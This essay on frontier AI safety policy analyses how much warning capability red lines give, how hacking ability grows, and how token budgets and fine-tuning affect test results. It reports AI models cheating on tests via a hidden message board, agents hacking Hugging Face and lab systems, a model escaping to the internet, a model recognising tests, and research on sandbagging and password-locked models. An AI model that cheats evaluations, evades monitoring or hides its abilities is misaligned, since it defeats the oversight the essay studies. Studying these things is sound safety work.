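Self-reporting is the problem that Anthropic could most easily reduce. The company chooses its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to remove from its reports. At first, it required outside review only for extremely capable models whose reports it had heavily redacted. Karnofsky defends this caution by arguing that such reviews are new and that a company has little recourse against an unfair verdict based on secret information. METR twice found weaknesses in Anthropic's case, which suggests that the reviews are worth that risk. But Anthropic had the right to redact METR's findings too. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that heavy redactions made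 them harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but argued that publishing the details would help others speed up.

Williams and Freund suggest commitments that Anthropic could have made without waiting for rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for models above a set level of ability. Neither would require Anthropic to stop work, so Karnofsky's argument about incentives hardly applies to them. Karnofsky and his critics agree that society cannot leave decisions about more demanding measures to the companies. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

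## How much warning is needed before a model becomes dangerous

Anthropic gave up its implied pause partly because it saw no way to build the strongest defenses before its models would need them. Any red line can fail this way. Lead time is the time from the first warning sign until adequate safeguards are working. A red line gives enough warning only if models take at least that long to become dangerous after crossing it.

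### The parts of lead time

Some of the lead time passes before anyone knows there is a problem. If a model crosses the line the day after a test, its developer won't find out until the next test. A company that tested only when preparing reports like Anthropic's, which can be six months apart, could lose half a year of lead time.

Testing takes time too. Automated questions take hours or days, but a trial with human volunteers takes months, and sometimes nobody has a hard enough test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building a simulated company network for its hardest hacking test. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. An OpenAI model broke in the first time AISI used the test.

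Then someone has to decide what the results mean. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, the top level in its rules, in an unreleased model called Astra. On September 1, 25 days later, the company confirmed that Astra had reached that level.

The last part, building the safeguards and checking that they work, varies most in length. OpenAI had worked on its biological safeguards for more than a year before it released ChatGPT Agent, but it strengthened its cyber safeguards for Astra within weeks.

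Suppose a company waits three months for its next test, spends two months running it and one month deciding, and then needs six months to build the safeguard. Its lead time is 12 months. It could shorten this by doing some of the work in parallel, as Anthropic did when it began preparing safeguards for Claude Opus 4 before it had the test results.

### Where the line has to sit

Suppose testers can express a model's ability as a number, such as the length of the hacking tasks it can complete, and that this number doubles every *d* months. Let *D* be the level at which models become dangerous and *R* the level of the red line. Then *t* months after the best model reaches the line:

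Ability = *R* × 2<sup>*t*/*d*</sup>

The safeguards are ready after *L* months, and ability should not reach *D* before then. Setting *t* to *L* and ability to *D* gives the highest safe position for the line:

*R* = *D* × 2<sup>−*L*/*d*</sup>

With a doubling time of four months and a lead time of 12:

*R* = *D* × 2<sup>−12/4</sup> = *D* / 8

If the danger began with tasks that take a human expert 40 hours, the company would have to act once its models could do five-hour tasks. These numbers are illustrative, and the rule has no margin for error. The line would have to be even lower if better elicitation could later make a model more capable after it had passed its tests.

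The rule assumes steady exponential growth, but ability rises in steps as new models come out, and a step can be large. If ability jumps by a factor of *J* just as models reach the line, the remaining warning is *L* − *d* × log<sub>2</sub>*J*. In the example, a fourfold jump uses up two doublings and leaves four months of warning instead of 12, while an eightfold jump leaves none. To keep the full 12 months despite a fourfold jump, the company would have to move the line from one-eighth of the dangerous level to one thirty-second.

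The rule also assumes that the danger tracks what the testers measure, which is harder to check. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real work is much messier than benchmark tasks. He cites OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks its systems could complete grew far more slowly than extrapolations from METR's tests had implied.

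If dangerous projects are similarly messy, a red line based on benchmarks will trigger too early. That is plausible for biological weapons, which require months of laboratory work. It is less plausible for hacking, where the goal is often as well defined as a test question and attackers may lose little by failing.

### Measured doubling times

AISI measures hacking ability by giving models tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a program. It times human experts on some of the tasks and estimates how long the others would take them. From the models' success rates, it works out how long a task can be, in expert time, for each model to complete it 80 percent of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was 16 minutes.

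AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in February 2026, AISI estimated this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. AISI calculates that METR's results on software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, estimated 5.7 months for hacking since 2024.

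These figures put the line at quite different shares of the dangerous level:

| Doubling time | Line with 12 months of lead time | Line with 6 months of lead time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 months | 35% | 59% |
| 5.7 months | 23% | 48% |
| 4.7 months | 17% | 41% |
| 4.2 months | 14% | 37% |

A company that relied on AISI's first estimate and wanted 12 months of warning would have set its red line at 35 percent of the dangerous level. If ability actually doubled every 4.7 months, its models would have become dangerous after about seven months, and its safeguards would have been five months late.

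The doubling time may be even shorter than 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which AISI tested after making that estimate, did substantially better than the trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend. METR found, using a different measure, that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate. If the doubling time for software tasks had also halved, to 2.1 months, a 12-month lead time would put the line at about 2 percent of the dangerous level.

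Many harmless models would cross a line that low. At that pace, shortening the lead time is probably more practical. Cutting it to six months would raise the line back to 14 percent. Slowing development would also raise the line, because it lengthens the doubling time.

The tests are also becoming too easy to show how capable the best models are. Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, even though AISI tightly limited how much text the model could process. Ballerano (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra è davvero AGI o non siamo ancora capaci di misurarla?* that METR's tests stop giving reliable figures for tasks that would take a person more than about 16 hours.

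METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, but Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 4.2 months, progress from 5 to 66 hours takes more than 15 months. A company that needed 12 months of warning could not have told from this result whether it still had that long.

### The laboratory trial

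For biological weapons, the best evidence comes from slow experiments. In February 2026, Anthropic said that it had supported an extensive laboratory trial, but that stronger models were available by the time such studies ended. It did not name the trial, but probably meant the one that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues described that month in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). That trial was the largest of its kind, and its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped found.

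The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Both groups worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June 26 and August 22, 2025. Their five tasks resembled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and the staff who assessed their work did not know who had used AI.

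Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the internet group, and the AI group generally got further through each task. Combining all the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

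This is moderately reassuring about the models of mid-2025, because it suggests that their high scores on biology questions overstated how much they could help a beginner in a laboratory. But the researchers had planned for 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the core tasks, and so few did that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The participants also had only four hours of training in using AI, and more practiced users might have gotten more out of the same models.

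Better models kept coming out during the trial. The AI group began with models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3. It gained access to GPT-5 on August 7 and to Claude Opus 4.1 on August 18, four days before the trial ended. By the time the researchers published their results on February 18, 2026, Anthropic had released Opus 4.6. On METR's software tests, GPT-5 could do tasks that take a person about three hours, and Opus 4.6 could do tasks that take about 12 hours. The models' ability to help with laboratory work may have improved much less, but the trial could not measure that improvement.

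Almost eight months passed between the trial's first session and publication, though the funders may have seen results sooner. If a red line required a trial like this before anyone acted, the trial could use up most of a 12-month lead time. Companies have good reason to start such trials while their models are well below the threshold, and to prepare safeguards before the results arrive.

### Hacking ability in 2025 and 2026

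Hacking is a better test of how much warning red lines give, because the warnings, thresholds and first serious incidents all came within about a year of one another.

OpenAI's models solved 27 percent of a set of hacking exercises in August 2025 and 76 percent by November, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance*. Late that year, the company warned that its coming models could reach "High", the level below Critical. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

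Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, its strongest hacking model, to partners (The Decoder, *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*). It released a safer version in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

Throughout May and June, a group of models taking OpenAI's cybersecurity tests used a hidden message board to work out how to cheat, and staff did not notice for weeks, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. On July 20, after finding that AI agents had compromised its research systems, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and brought it back with restrictions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. It also paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks.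 Anthropic paused some training for several weeks after two incidents of its own, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's Critical level covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI designated Astra Critical on September 1, after getting more evidence from outside experts and automated tests, and released the model two days later.

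On September 20, another OpenAI model got onto the public internet during training, through a gap in the company's network restrictions. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. The company said the pause would last until it had confirmed the repair and tested its systems against further attacks. It also decided never to resume training that model.

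The Greek news site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped training for the rest of September. In October, the company announced that it would train its most advanced models on stored copies of web pages, without access to the open internet. OpenAI later said the pause had come at "a real competitive cost".

The intervals were short:

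| From | To | Time between them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's warning about High models, late 2025 | First High model, February 2026 | At most about 3 months |
| First High model, February 2026 | Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | 5 months |
| First use of the hidden message board, May 2026 | Hugging Face attack, July 2026 | About 2 months |
| First High model, February 2026 | OpenAI unable to rule out Critical, August 7 | 6 months |
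| OpenAI unable to rule out Critical, August 7 | Critical designation, September 1 | 25 days |
| Critical designation, September 1 | Model reaches the internet, September 20 | 19 days |

A model reached the High threshold five months before the attack, which might have been enough time if OpenAI had used it to secure its own tests. But the company's monitoring did not cover every test in which models used tools. OpenAI did not classify any model as Critical until more than a month after the attack, which was too late to help. Staff also missed the first signs for weeks, and moving the thresholds would not have fixed that.

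How sudden a jump in capability looks can also depend on the choice of test. GPT-5.6 Sol failed AISI's simulated network every time, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in every run it completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). The security firm Irregular tested both models at several levels of difficulty and found a more gradual change. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14 to 63 percent on easy challenges and from 17 to 39 percent on hard ones, and that neither model solved any in the top category.

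A company that waited for a model to break into AISI's network would have had no warning. Graded tests are therefore much better for setting an early red line. AISI's result is weaker evidence about real attacks, because the network had no human defenders and a configuration error gave the models an easier start than AISI intended.

### Safeguards built in weeks

OpenAI's response to the July attack is the best evidence that a long lead time may be unnecessary. It restarted its largest training run on August 28, less than six weeks after it restricted its research systems. In tests of attempts to bypass safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran tests designed to induce models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Sol tried this 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did.

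OpenAI also made detection faster. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its new monitors are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a possible problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. The company estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored models. Staff had previously missed warning signs for weeks, so this could shorten the lead time a great deal.

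Safeguards against misuse have improved quickly too. Anthropic put its ASL-3 protections in place at what it called a reasonable cost. AISI's testers needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak for one model but several hours for a later one, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tested.

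But by July, OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber safeguards with each release since February, so the few weeks before Astra's release were only the last stage of the work. The safeguards also turned out to be incomplete. The September breach came 23 days after the large training run restarted, and OpenAI admitted that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. If the lead time is counted to the end of the September pause, it was at least ten weeks, not six.

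Astra's perfect score on the temptation test is also less reassuring because safety testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, according to Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

A company needs less warning if it can keep people away from the danger while it prepares safeguards. If the danger comes only from public use, the company can hold the model back until the safeguards work, as OpenAI did with Astra. Holding back a model does not protect against theft or against misbehavior during training, so those dangers require safeguards before the dangerous capability appears.

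Holding back one model also does little to limit others. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra, the computing power it gave to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but increases for its other models offset about 85 percent of that drop. Competitors keep developing their own models too. Lyptus found that open models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones in hacking, so hospitals and other likely targets may have only about six months to prepare after a closed model first shows a dangerous ability, even if its developer never releases the model.

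### How to find out how much warning is enough

Companies could replace much of this guesswork by publishing four dates for each threshold: when the first sign appeared, when they finished testing, when they made a decision, and when outside testers first failed to break the safeguards. OpenAI's 2026 disclosures come fairly close to this, but they cover only one company and mostly one kind of danger.

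Companies could also test the rule. When a model reaches a line meant to give 12 months of warning, the company could publish a forecast of which abilities will appear by when. If dangerous abilities repeatedly appeared earlier than forecast, the line would be too high. If they repeatedly failed to appear, the company could raise the line to avoid burdening harmless models.

In biology, researchers would need to repeat the same laboratory trial with each new generation of models to measure how quickly the models' help to novices is growing. The trials would also have to be larger. If about 7 percent of people succeed without AI, reliably detecting a doubling of that rate would take roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as in the 2025 trial. AI companies could reasonably share the cost, since they all need the answer.

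Even with better measurements, someone would have to choose how often a red line may fail to give enough warning. A line that gives enough warning nine times out of ten may be good enough when a company can withdraw a model and fix the problem. That success rate would be a poor standard for stolen or openly published weights, because nobody can take them back.

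## How much test results depend on the testers' effort

How close a model seems to a red line depends partly on when its testers stop each attempt. AISI's estimate that hacking ability doubles every 4.7 months came from tests with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI later raised the limit to 50 million. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models could then complete much longer tasks 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the tasks would take a human expert:

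| | Limit of 2.5 million tokens | Limit of 50 million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trend for the leading models | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |
| One recent leading model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |

Going from two hours to 14 hours takes 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months at AISI's original pace. A company that needed 12 months of warning and tested only at the lower limit could lose all 12 months before it saw an alarming result.

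The limit also affects the measured speed of progress. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60 percent steeper at the higher limit. If the 4.7-month estimate needed the same correction, the doubling time would fall to about 2.9 months.

### Larger computing budgets

Testers limit tokens to keep tests affordable. Until recently, this rarely changed the results, because models got stuck early and wasted the remaining tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, dates the change to the models of November 2025. About 8 percent of AISI's hacking tasks went unsolved until the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

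Success rates rose by roughly the same number of points each time AISI doubled the budget. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 percent with 50 million. A curve of that shape through those two points is:

Success rate (%) = 5 + 5.4 × log<sub>2</sub>(budget / 2 million)

The model's success rate would reach about 35 percent at 100 million tokens. If a company set its red line at 20 percent, the same model would stay below it in a short test and cross it in a long one.

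McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked at a wider range of tasks. They ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. When a model's working text grew too long, the model summarized the earlier part and carried on, and on most of the benchmarks it could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. The extra budget mattered a lot on some benchmarks and hardly at all on others:

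| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
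| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems. The two software benchmarks already had generous budgets, so their small gains do not mean budgets are unimportant for software. HealthBench is a real exception, because its scores barely moved when the budget grew more than 600-fold.

On AISI's hacking tasks, the success rates of all ten models were still rising when testing stopped at 50 million tokens, though the threshold for "still rising" was low. McFadyen and colleagues required only that the last doubling of the token budget imply a gain of at least one percentage point per tenfold increase. With five attempts at each of 71 tasks, two successes in the second half of the budget would have been enough. The tasks that models solved only after 10 million tokens are better evidence that the remaining gains matter. AISI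 also reports that the latest models scored even higher with more than 100 million tokens.

Long simulated attacks show why a token limit can be misleading. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. At 100 million tokens, three of the five models that McFadyen and colleagues compared were still improving. The other two had leveled off: the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, probably because it could go no further, and the newest, Mythos Preview, after completing most of the steps.

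Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, needed even more. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, Help Net Security reports. A limit of 50 million tokens would have turned at least half of its successes into failures. AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI thought better tools, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

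These budgets are small for a serious attacker. In AISI's earlier tests, a run limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testers pay much more in total because they need many runs. At $10 per run, five attempts by each of ten models at each of 71 tasks would cost about $35,000. A large developer can easily afford that, but a small outside tester may not be able to.

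### Why newer models gain more

A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs grows roughly in line with the time a person would need: thousands for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a one-week task. As models become able to do longer tasks, a limit that was once generous can become too low to show the best they can do.

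Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* warns that when a model does better with more tokens, longer thinking hasn't necessarily made it more capable. It may have just needed the tokens to finish the job, since a large program takes many tokens to write, however skilled the writer. For a red line, the practical consequence is the same, because a test that stops too early records a failure in both cases. But the difference matters for forecasts, because if a model only needed room to finish, extra tokens beyond that point may add little.

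McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models mostly used large token budgets to solve harder tasks and to solve them more reliably. Reductions in the number of tokens needed for the same tasks were less consistent. A safety margin based on how much last year's model gained from a larger budget may therefore be too small for this year's model.

The gains may also extend beyond anything the developer saw in training. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) explains that some models improve only up to the largest amount of computing they used per task in training, while others keep improving past it. He thinks the ability to keep improving is fairly recent and makes testing for dangerous capabilities much harder. A developer whose model has this ability cannot assume that training has shown the best the model can do.

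### Where extra budget does not help

A model that fails a task after running out of tokens might have failed with more tokens too. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model hit its token limit on about 81 percent of the tasks it failed in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, but raising the limit barely improved its success rate. The model was probably using its tokens on approaches that didn't work.

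Extra spending may also help AI systems more with attack than with defense. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that success on the hacking benchmark Cybench rose with the money and tokens available, while extra spending did not meaningfully improve results on a set of defensive security tasks. If this holds more widely, defenders cannot count on matching attackers' gains by buying the same amount of computing. But this is a single comparison, and the two benchmarks may differ in other ways.

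AISI thinks extra computing helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or trying an exploit. McFadyen and colleagues found some direct evidence for this. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the model got automatic feedback on whether each answer was correct, but only 9.3 points without it. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and HealthBench, the feedback made no statistically clear difference.

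AISI's hacking tests gave models this kind of feedback. Real hackers usually get it too, but a novice planning laboratory work often would not. None of the seven benchmarks measured help with biological weapons, so the large gains in hacking are weak evidence about how a bigger budget would affect that help.

A single score at a fixed budget is therefore adequate only if the curve levels off early. METR (2026) notes that the common alternative, reporting the score at the plateau, stops making sense if no plateau appears. Testers can instead report the cost of reaching a given score. Irregular proposes the cost per success, which is the total cost of the attempts divided by the number of successes. If runs cost $10 each and one in 20 succeeds, a success costs about $200. This figure may be more useful than a 5 percent success rate to someone judging whether criminals could afford the attack.

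### Better tools and repeated attempts

More elaborate software around a model does not always improve its results. METR (2026) compared its own simple agent programs with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their models. METR used each to estimate the length of software tasks a model could complete, then resampled the results. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's programs in 50.7 percent of the resamples, about what chance would give. GPT-5 did better with Codex in only 14.5 percent.

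METR then worried that Claude Code had run out of tokens, so it raised the limit from 8 million to 32 million. The preliminary result barely changed. This is good evidence that the elicitation gap isn't always large, at least for software tasks and the models of 2025. But Claude Code and Codex usually work with a person who checks in on them. METR's tests had no such person, though GPT-5 ended many runs by writing a report to a user.

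Models can solve more problems with several short attempts than with one long one. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget, and counted the ten as a success if any of them worked. On Humanity's Last Exam, the success rate rose from 42 to 61 percent. On FrontierMath it rose only from 62.5 to 65.3 percent, and three of the newest models did worse with ten attempts, probably because each attempt was too short.

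A curve that has leveled off may therefore show the limit of one method rather than of the model. METR's researchers saw this with RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. They expected early models to stop improving, and single attempts did level off over time. But the best result kept improving as the researchers added more independent attempts, according to joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*. A simple program could have run those attempts in sequence and kept the best one, because the model could see its score as it worked.

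### Earlier estimates of the gap

Before large token budgets became important, researchers had already tried to measure how much a finished model could improve. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, expressed the gains as extra training compute. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* gets a better score after some improvement, and that reaching the same score without the improvement would have taken compute *C′*. The compute-equivalent gain is:

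CEG = *C′* / *C*

For example, a small version of GPT-3 generated 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a second model picked the most promising one. This beat a much larger version that answered directly. The larger version had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the compute-equivalent gain was more than 26.

| Improvement | Gain on at least one benchmark | Extra training, as a share of the original | Computing per use |
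| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A few worked examples in the prompt | More than 26 | None | 5 to 50 times as much |
| Step-by-step reasoning | More than 9 | None | 10 times as much |
| A web browser | More than 13 | About 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Choosing among 100 solutions | More than 26 | About 0.05% | 200 times as much |
| An agent that searches and revises | More than 10 | None | About 80 times as much |

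Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5. One good technique could therefore improve performance on a particular task as much as the fourfold growth in effective compute that triggered new tests under Anthropic's 2025 policy. This helps explain why the policy counted progress in elicitation separately.

These figures are rough estimates that Davidson and colleagues took from other people's experiments, and they had little confidence in any single one. Each gain also applies only to the benchmark that produced it, just as a calculator helps with arithmetic but not with history. One of their formulas put the gain from better mathematical data and majority voting at 1.2 million, which they considered implausible. Their main policy conclusion does not depend on exact numbers. Fine-tuning usually costs less than 1 percent of the original training, so many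 people can improve a model after its release. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested that developers act before a model reaches the dangerous level, to leave room for later improvements.

METR (2024) tested models on 195 fairly easy tasks, such as fixing a server or building a simple website. Before OpenAI taught GPT-4 to follow instructions, it completed about 5 percent. OpenAI's later training raised this to 30 percent. That improvement was about as large as the difference between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 when both had METR's best tools.

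METR then added tools, improved the prompts and had a second model choose among eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose to 38 percent, an increase small enough to be due to chance. METR tentatively concluded that testers miss a lot of a model's ability if it lacks basic training to act on instructions, but that much larger gains are hard to find after that training. METR had spent only a day or two on the version of GPT-4 without this training, so it may have overestimated how much the training helped. It also lacked full access to the model, so it may have underestimated the later gains.

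The models in that experiment had stopped improving by 500,000 tokens. Two years later, models were still solving new hacking tasks with 100 times as many tokens. METR's finding was reasonable for GPT-4, but a developer that used it to set a safety margin would have badly underestimated later models' hacking ability.

### Hiding an ability to test the testers

All these experiments show that one method gets more out of a model than another, but nobody knows how much ability remains hidden. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) got around this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by hiding an ability themselves.

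Researchers trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried different methods of recovering the hidden ability without the password. The score with the password showed what the model could do, so they could calculate how much of the ability each method had missed. For example, if a model scored 10 percent when locked, 60 percent with the password and 50 percent after one of these attempts, the method would have recovered four-fifths of the hidden ability.

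Fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training on examples from one area usually recovered hidden performance in the others too, even when each area had its own password.

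The failures are more informative for red lines:

- **Weak examples.** When the solutions came from a less capable model, the locked model improved but often stayed well below its true ability, however many examples it received. Greenblatt and colleagues pointed out that this weakened Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which had used examples from an earlier Claude.
- **Examples that the model could not imitate well.** Fine-tuning on reference answers never fully recovered the ability to explain mistakes in code.
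- **Too few successes to reward.** Without good examples, the researchers let the model try tasks and trained it on its better answers. This recovered most of the hidden coding ability. It worked much less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated such a weak one that it rarely found a correct solution.
- **Training on the wrong tasks.** Examples from an area outside the lock did little to open it.

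A password is also an unusually simple way to hide an ability. Greenblatt and colleagues trained some small models with the lock from the start instead of adding it afterward. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many examples, although the total was still small.

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues used circuit-breaking to make a model's hidden ability harder to recover. This technique changes the model's internal processing as well as its answers. Better prompts still recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on code-writing tasks. The researchers recommended fine-tuning whenever testers have the access to do it.

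Later work extended these experiments to more models and methods. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes a method that directly adjusts a model's internal activity. It needs only about 40 pairs of examples showing the model with its ability hidden and with it visible. The tests included eleven password-locked models, and the method fell short on the circuit-broken ones.

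The pairs are a problem in practice, because a tester who can already make the ability appear has little left to discover. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) therefore avoids the password and instead supplies the beginning of the model's answer. This recovers part of the ability, which the method then builds on.

Models may also recognize tests or underperform on them. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) found that further training could recover hidden abilities, but it used only ten test models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate how often the method would fail. It also cautions that abilities may be easier to recover from a password-locked model, which is trained to underperform unless given a password, than from a model that underperforms on its own.

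### When fine-tuning gives a trustworthy upper estimate

Fine-tuning is most trustworthy when testers have excellent examples of the task, or when they can grade answers reliably and the model already gets some right. Many hacking tasks meet these conditions, because human experts can write solutions and a program can check whether an attack worked. If a fine-tuned model still fails, and its results have leveled off with good tools and a large budget, testers have fairly strong reason to believe it lacks the ability. Fine-tuning alone is not enough, because it does not measure what tools and longer attempts would add.

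Testers have much less reason to be confident when the model's ability might exceed that of the best human experts. Nobody can then write good enough examples, and if the model rarely succeeds by chance, training has little to reward. For biological weapons, testers also have to train the model on harmless substitutes. Examples from outside the lock failed, which suggests that training on substitutes could leave the dangerous skill hidden.

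Fine-tuning can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, because a long training run may teach the model something new instead of revealing what it could already do. The result may be too pessimistic for a model that the public can use only through a website, but it is a fair estimate if attackers could get the weights and do the same training themselves.

Even a good upper estimate of a model's capabilities can go out of date. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* warns that training methods, or the software around a model, might improve radically after a developer publishes the weights. Amateurs might then be able to do things with the model that a skilled team could not when testing it.

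## How much effort a red line should assume

A company can retest a model on its own servers whenever better elicitation methods appear, but it can do nothing about a copy that someone else holds. The allowance a red line makes for future methods should therefore depend on who could get the model and how long it would stay useful to them.

### Expert testers and patient thieves

In an exchange on an AI safety forum, apparently from early 2024, two participants disagreed about whether good fine-tuning is enough. One defended a fairly simple method in which a specialist in the dangerous subject and a specialist in language models write worked solutions, including the reasoning and tool use, and train the model on them. They give the model several attempts at each task, and the company also monitors how customers use the model.

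The defender thought outsiders would rarely get more out of a model than this. If a model were available only through the company's service, an attacker would need many rounds of trial and error to beat the experts, and the company would probably notice. Attackers could experiment privately on a model with open weights, but open models were then well behind closed ones, and the defender doubted that better methods could make up the difference. The defender also thought a model that had learned mostly by predicting text was unlikely to hide a dangerous ability during testing and then find its own way to cause a catastrophe.

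The critic accepted most of this but worried about theft. Suppose a company tests a model as well as anyone can and finds nothing alarming, so it gives the model only ordinary security. North Korea steals it. Two years later, better elicitation makes the stolen copy dangerous. The company would have guarded the model far better if the test had shown what the model could eventually do.

Both arguments can be right, because they concern different attackers. A customer has to outdo today's testers while the company is monitoring, whereas someone who steals the model can wait for better techniques. Some of the defender's assumptions are also out of date. Companies now train their leading models heavily with reinforcement learning as well as text prediction, and open models are only months behind closed ones.

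Anthropic's 2025 policy shows how the theft problem can arise in practice. A model clearly below the thresholds needed security that would stop most opportunistic attackers. Even the next level of security did not have to stop state programs that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic excluded these programs because further testing was supposed to confirm that the model would not help them much. But tests using only current methods could not confirm this for a state willing to keep the model for two years and apply newer methods to it.

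### Crossing the line after training

The critic also pointed out that a new method that needs few resources can push a finished model over a red line. Persuading a company to delete a model is harder than persuading it not to train one. The defender conceded this and called it probably the main weakness of a policy of testing models and stopping when the results are bad. The defender hoped, but was unsure, that progress in elicitation would slow enough for a large safety margin to cover it. That now seems less likely, at least in hacking, because newer models have gained more from large token budgets than older ones did.

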